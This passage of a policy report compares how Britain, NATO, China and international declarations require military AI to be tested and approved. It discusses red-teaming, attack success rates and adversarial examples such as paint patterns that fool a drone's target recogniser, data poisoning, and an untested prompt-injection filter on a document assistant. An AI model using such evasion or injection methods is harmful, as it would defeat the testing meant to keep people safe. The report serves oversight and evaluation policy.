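| The red team's time and access | Low | High |
| Success rates for each type of attack | Moderate | High |
| The pattern or hidden instruction that worked | Very high | Low, except to other testers |

The department could usually publish the first two rows, even for classified systems if it combined the figures for many systems. Whether to publish success rates is harder to decide. An enemy would learn from a high rate which attack to try, but without the rates, nobody outside can tell whether a completed test went well.

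Auditors and congressional staff with security clearances can see what the public can't, including the attacks themselves. They would need technical help to interpret what they see, because a low attack success rate can mean either a strong system or a weak red team. GAO could ask a second red team to attack a few of the systems that did well. If the new team quickly broke into most of them, Congress would have good reason to doubt the other results.

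## How do Britain, NATO and other states set and check their standards?

Britain has published a directive on military AI that binds its defence ministry staff. NATO and the international declarations mostly leave each state to check itself. None of them clearly requires a red team to attack an AI system before use, whereas the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 names four attacks that testers must include. Very little is public about what China requires.

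| | Does it bind? | Does it require attack testing? | Who approves a system? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes, on ministry staff | It requires analysis of attacks, but not a red team | Officials at a level set by the risk, or ministers | The directive and general progress reports |
| NATO's AI strategy | Politically, not legally | It requires security testing, but names no attacks | Each ally, or NATO for its own systems | The principles and main goals |
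| China's equipment-testing regulations | Yes, on the armed forces | Unknown for AI | Military authorities | Official summaries |
| Political Declaration on military AI | No | It asks for security testing, but names no attacks | Each state | The text and the list of endorsers |
| REAIM summit documents | No | No | Each state | The texts |

### What Britain's directive requires

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out Britain's rules in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a Joint Service Publication (JSP 936) that sets policy for the ministry and the armed forces. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. It covers image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, so it would apply to both the drone and the document assistant. The American manual leaves out reinforcement learning and language models.

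The cover note makes the directive's "must" less strict by calling the directive an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools are still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

| Who | What they must produce |
|---|---|
| Project team | An ethical risk assessment, analyses of hazards and security threats, and evidence that the model meets its requirements |
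| Separate verification team | An independent check of the model, using data kept apart from the training and test data |
| Supplier, if the contract requires it | Proof of competence, and reasons to trust any third-party software in the product |
| Each defence organisation | A yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor can check |

British officials call the whole process assurance, which means arranging evidence into an argument about how far to trust a system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides this argument into claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For the drone, the claim might be that it recognises disguised launchers, and the evidence might be 30 flights over a Welsh training area in June. The team would have to explain why the results of those flights should hold in Estonia in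 January. The paper warns that claims and evidence without this reasoning give only the appearance of assurance.

JSP 936 covers attack testing indirectly. Teams must analyse reasonable threats to the system, its supply chain and its data, including poisoned data and misleading inputs. They must add safeguards and report any remaining known weaknesses to the official who owns the risk. They must also show how the model performs across its intended conditions, including realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely outside them. The directive notes that an enemy may push a system outside them.

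The directive could be read as requiring the army to fly the drone over launchers that a hostile team has painted, or as allowing it to list the threats and then test the recogniser only in fog and snow. The directive doesn't mention red teams or specify what access an attacker should have. A painted launcher in good light at normal range arguably falls within the drone's intended conditions, so the rule about inputs outside those conditions might not apply. The directive is clearest about civilian robots and vehicles that the ministry buys for military use. Teams must test how far their performance drops in military conditions, and should take particular note of hostile action.

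The second part of JSP 936 may be more specific about attacks, but its risk toolkit isn't public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics training tool.

### Who approves a British system

Who approves a project depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines impact and likelihood. The organisation running the project approves minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a ministry-wide body such as the investment committee. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

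The rating uses residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. That makes sense for a mechanical guard that fails at a known rate, but defences for AI often fail once attackers adapt to them. Suppose a team rates the document assistant's risk as severe without its injection filter and moderate with it. Approval then drops from the second permanent secretary to the team's own organisation because of a filter that perhaps nobody has attacked. It would be safer to keep the higher level of approval until a red team had tested the filter.

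Another clause lets teams argue that an AI system poses no more risk than the people or technology it replaces. If human analysts miss 10% of launchers and the drone's recogniser misses 5%, the recogniser passes. But a good paint pattern might raise the recogniser's miss rate to 80% while barely affecting the analysts'. The comparison therefore needs figures for disguised launchers too.

### Dstl, LASR and the other British testers

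In Britain, 17 defence organisations, including the Army and the nuclear weapons maker AWE, each have a Responsible AI Senior Officer who oversees their use of AI. Project teams, suppliers and specialists do the testing. The officers aren't "developers, testers, or certifiers", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), which summarises their yearly statements.

The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) provides some of that expertise. It wrote an introductory guide to assuring AI and autonomous systems and helped create the ethics training tool. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched in November 2024 with about £8 million, studies how attackers could exploit AI and how to stop them. Its partners include Dstl, universities, the UK AI Security Institute and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.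 JSP 936 gives neither laboratory the power to approve or block a system, and no public report seems to describe either attacking an AI system in British service.

GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre has also published a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* describes it as an aid to threat modelling. The vocabulary could help a project team write the threat analysis that JSP 936 requires.

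The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a newer platform for comparing products before the ministry buys them. It can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. It is for initial screening, and the ministry plans fuller tests before deployment. Because the top scorer is picked from many models, its lead will probably be partly due to luck.

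In June 2026, UK defence leaders announced that they would work with the AI Security Institute on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task" (UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026)). "Any task" seems too ambitious, since testing the document assistant also requires analysts.

### How far Britain has put the rules into practice

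The ministry described its progress in October 2025 as being at a "formative stage". In their statements, the senior officers all identified a shortage of qualified staff as the main difficulty. The published summary gives no count of AI systems, completed tests or successful attacks, so outsiders can't use it to check compliance.

Other reviewers have found similar problems. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary and so a weak source, reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including whether the evidence and argument are adequate. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that the duty to monitor a model "at an appropriate rate" has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. A supplier could therefore deliver a model that passed its tests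 and have no clear duty to help when it starts to fail.

JSP 936 requires staff to label products that AI helped to make, but the Ministry of Defence doesn't centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output (Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*). If someone hijacked an AI assistant that staff used for these documents, investigators would struggle to find every one it had affected.

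External scrutiny is mostly advisory. The UK Ministry of Defence's ethics panel of academics, industry figures and campaigners met in February 2025 and not again until December. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked to meet more often and wanted an updated policy to address AI agents and cyber security. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards.

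Britain is also trying to move faster. Its Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce has "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, though the government says the taskforce will still follow strict assurance processes. The exemptions look narrower than the Pentagon board's power to waive test rules, but "procedural controls" is vague. A published list of the exemptions would show whether any affect testing.

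JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026. As of early December, it is unclear whether the ministry has finished one.

The directive doesn't cover intelligence agencies outside the ministry, such as GCHQ. CETaS (2024), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, warned that AI from outside suppliers could reach British national security bodies without robust security testing. It found that nobody had yet made a concrete proposal for assurance that met those bodies' particular needs.

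### NATO's strategy and its review board

NATO's members agreed in 2021 to test the safety, security and robustness of their AI throughout its life, using NATO or national certification procedures. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the alliance's July 2024 revision of its AI strategy expanded brief suggestions on testing into a more detailed list of tasks. NATO now wants to set up the main parts of an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, along with shared standards and assessment templates.

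"Landscape" suggests a network of existing test centres rather than a single NATO laboratory. According to CDO Magazine, the revised strategy also calls for better access to specialised facilities so that NATO can work out good practice for certifying AI. So the allies had agreed to use certification before they knew how to certify AI. The published goals don't specify a number of test runs or require an adaptive red team.

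NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is supposed to help allies put the principles into practice. NATO describes it as a forum for allies and the focal point for governing responsible use of AI. Defence ministers agreed to create the board in October 2022, and its first task was to develop a certification standard that includes quality controls and ways to reduce risk (NATO). NATO hoped to finish the standard by the end of 2023, but JSP 936 said it was still in development in November 2024. It is unclear whether the board has finished it since.

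A finished standard would help allies ask the same questions and record the answers the same way. It wouldn't automatically bind them, and the board has no public power to enter an ally's laboratory and repeat a test.

### Why allies can't simply accept each other's results

Suppose the United States tests the drone and Britain wants to buy it. Under JSP 936, the British senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy. The team must also analyse any differences between the test environment and the one where Britain will use the drone. However, the Americans may refuse to share the model, the test pictures or the paint patterns that worked. The same problem would arise if Britain were the seller, because its rules classify a model trained on secret data at least as highly as the data.

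To judge the drone, Britain needs to know how often attacks succeed over each type of terrain, not just overall. If the best attack worked in 2% of American test runs over desert and 30% of those over woodland, and 90% of the runs were over desert, the overall success rate would be 4.8%. But if 80% of Britain's flights were over woodland, the same attack would succeed about 24% of the time. Britain could calculate this from the separate rates without seeing the model or the pattern.

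A small repeat test would also help. Suppose British testers made 20 independent runs with their own attack and fooled the drone five times. If the true rate were 5%, a result at least that bad would happen in only about one in 400 such tests. Britain would then know that the American figure was a poor guide to its own risk. It still couldn't tell whether the cause was the woodland, a better British attack or a weak American red team.

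The Americans could run Britain's attacks and return only the scores, but Britain would have to reveal what it knew about fooling such drones. Alternatively, cleared British staff could run the attacks at an American site. The Americans could also share a hash of the tested model so Britain could check that it had received the same version.

War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that Britain gained access to Ukrainian battlefield data for training military AI in August 2026, and that a partnership with the United States followed in September. JSP 936 requires teams to document where third-party data comes from and check it for weaknesses that an enemy has introduced. Checking battlefield pictures will be difficult because Russia controls much of what appears in them. The article also calls for mandatory testing and reports fears in Westminster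 that Britain depends too heavily on American technology.

### What is known about China

China's official documents don't show how its military tests AI. Regulations on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. Official summaries describe a sequence of performance tests, operational tests and evaluation in service, which resembles the American division between developmental and operational testing. The regulations cover equipment in general, and the summaries give no procedure for testing a model by attacking it. Most of China's military standards are not public.

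In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on weapons, China called on states to make military AI safe, reliable and controllable, and to improve their ability to assess its security. The paper does not set a test standard. China has also published a civilian standard for assessing the security of machine-learning algorithms, but it is only a recommendation, and no public evidence shows that the armed forces must use it.

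Chinese military writing focuses more on attacks. Essays in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, discuss defeating an enemy's AI through its data, algorithms and computing power. These methods roughly match the poisoning, evasion and hacking that Western testers worry about. Chinese defence scholars have also written about poor military data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders can't trust.

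Outsiders can reasonably infer that some Chinese officers understand these attacks and see that their own systems might be vulnerable. There seems to be no public evidence that Chinese testers use the attacks on Chinese weapons. An essay in a military newspaper may express one officer's opinion, or be meant partly for foreign readers. The secrecy isn't evidence of weak testing either, because a country with a strict programme would also have reason to hide its results.

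### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. It asks states to rigorously test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI, within clearly defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, states should also make sure its critical safety features haven't degraded. The wording on testing closely resembles NATO's 2021 principle.

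By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but China, Russia and India had not. Endorsement creates no legal duty, and it is unclear how active the group has been since the American administration changed in January 2025.

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a separate series of summits.

| Summit | What the document does about testing | Who supported it |
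|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Calls in general terms for responsible military use | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Commits states to discuss rigorous test protocols and better cyber security, among other measures | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Stresses risk assessment and robust testing | 35 of the 85 states attending, including Britain but not the United States or China |

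Support fell as the documents became more detailed, though politics may explain this better than the wording on testing does. SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, looked for ways to reconcile faster buying of military AI with states' commitments to use it responsibly. The two can conflict because a government under pressure to field a system quickly can shorten its tests without openly breaking a promise to test "rigorously".

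Nobody verifies whether states keep these commitments. Neither process has inspectors, compulsory reports or penalties. Inspection would be difficult even if states wanted it, because an inspector who saw the results of attack tests would learn how to defeat the weapon. A state could also change the software as soon as the inspector left. The A Coruña document encourages states to share information about national oversight where this is consistent with national security, but each state decides what it can share.
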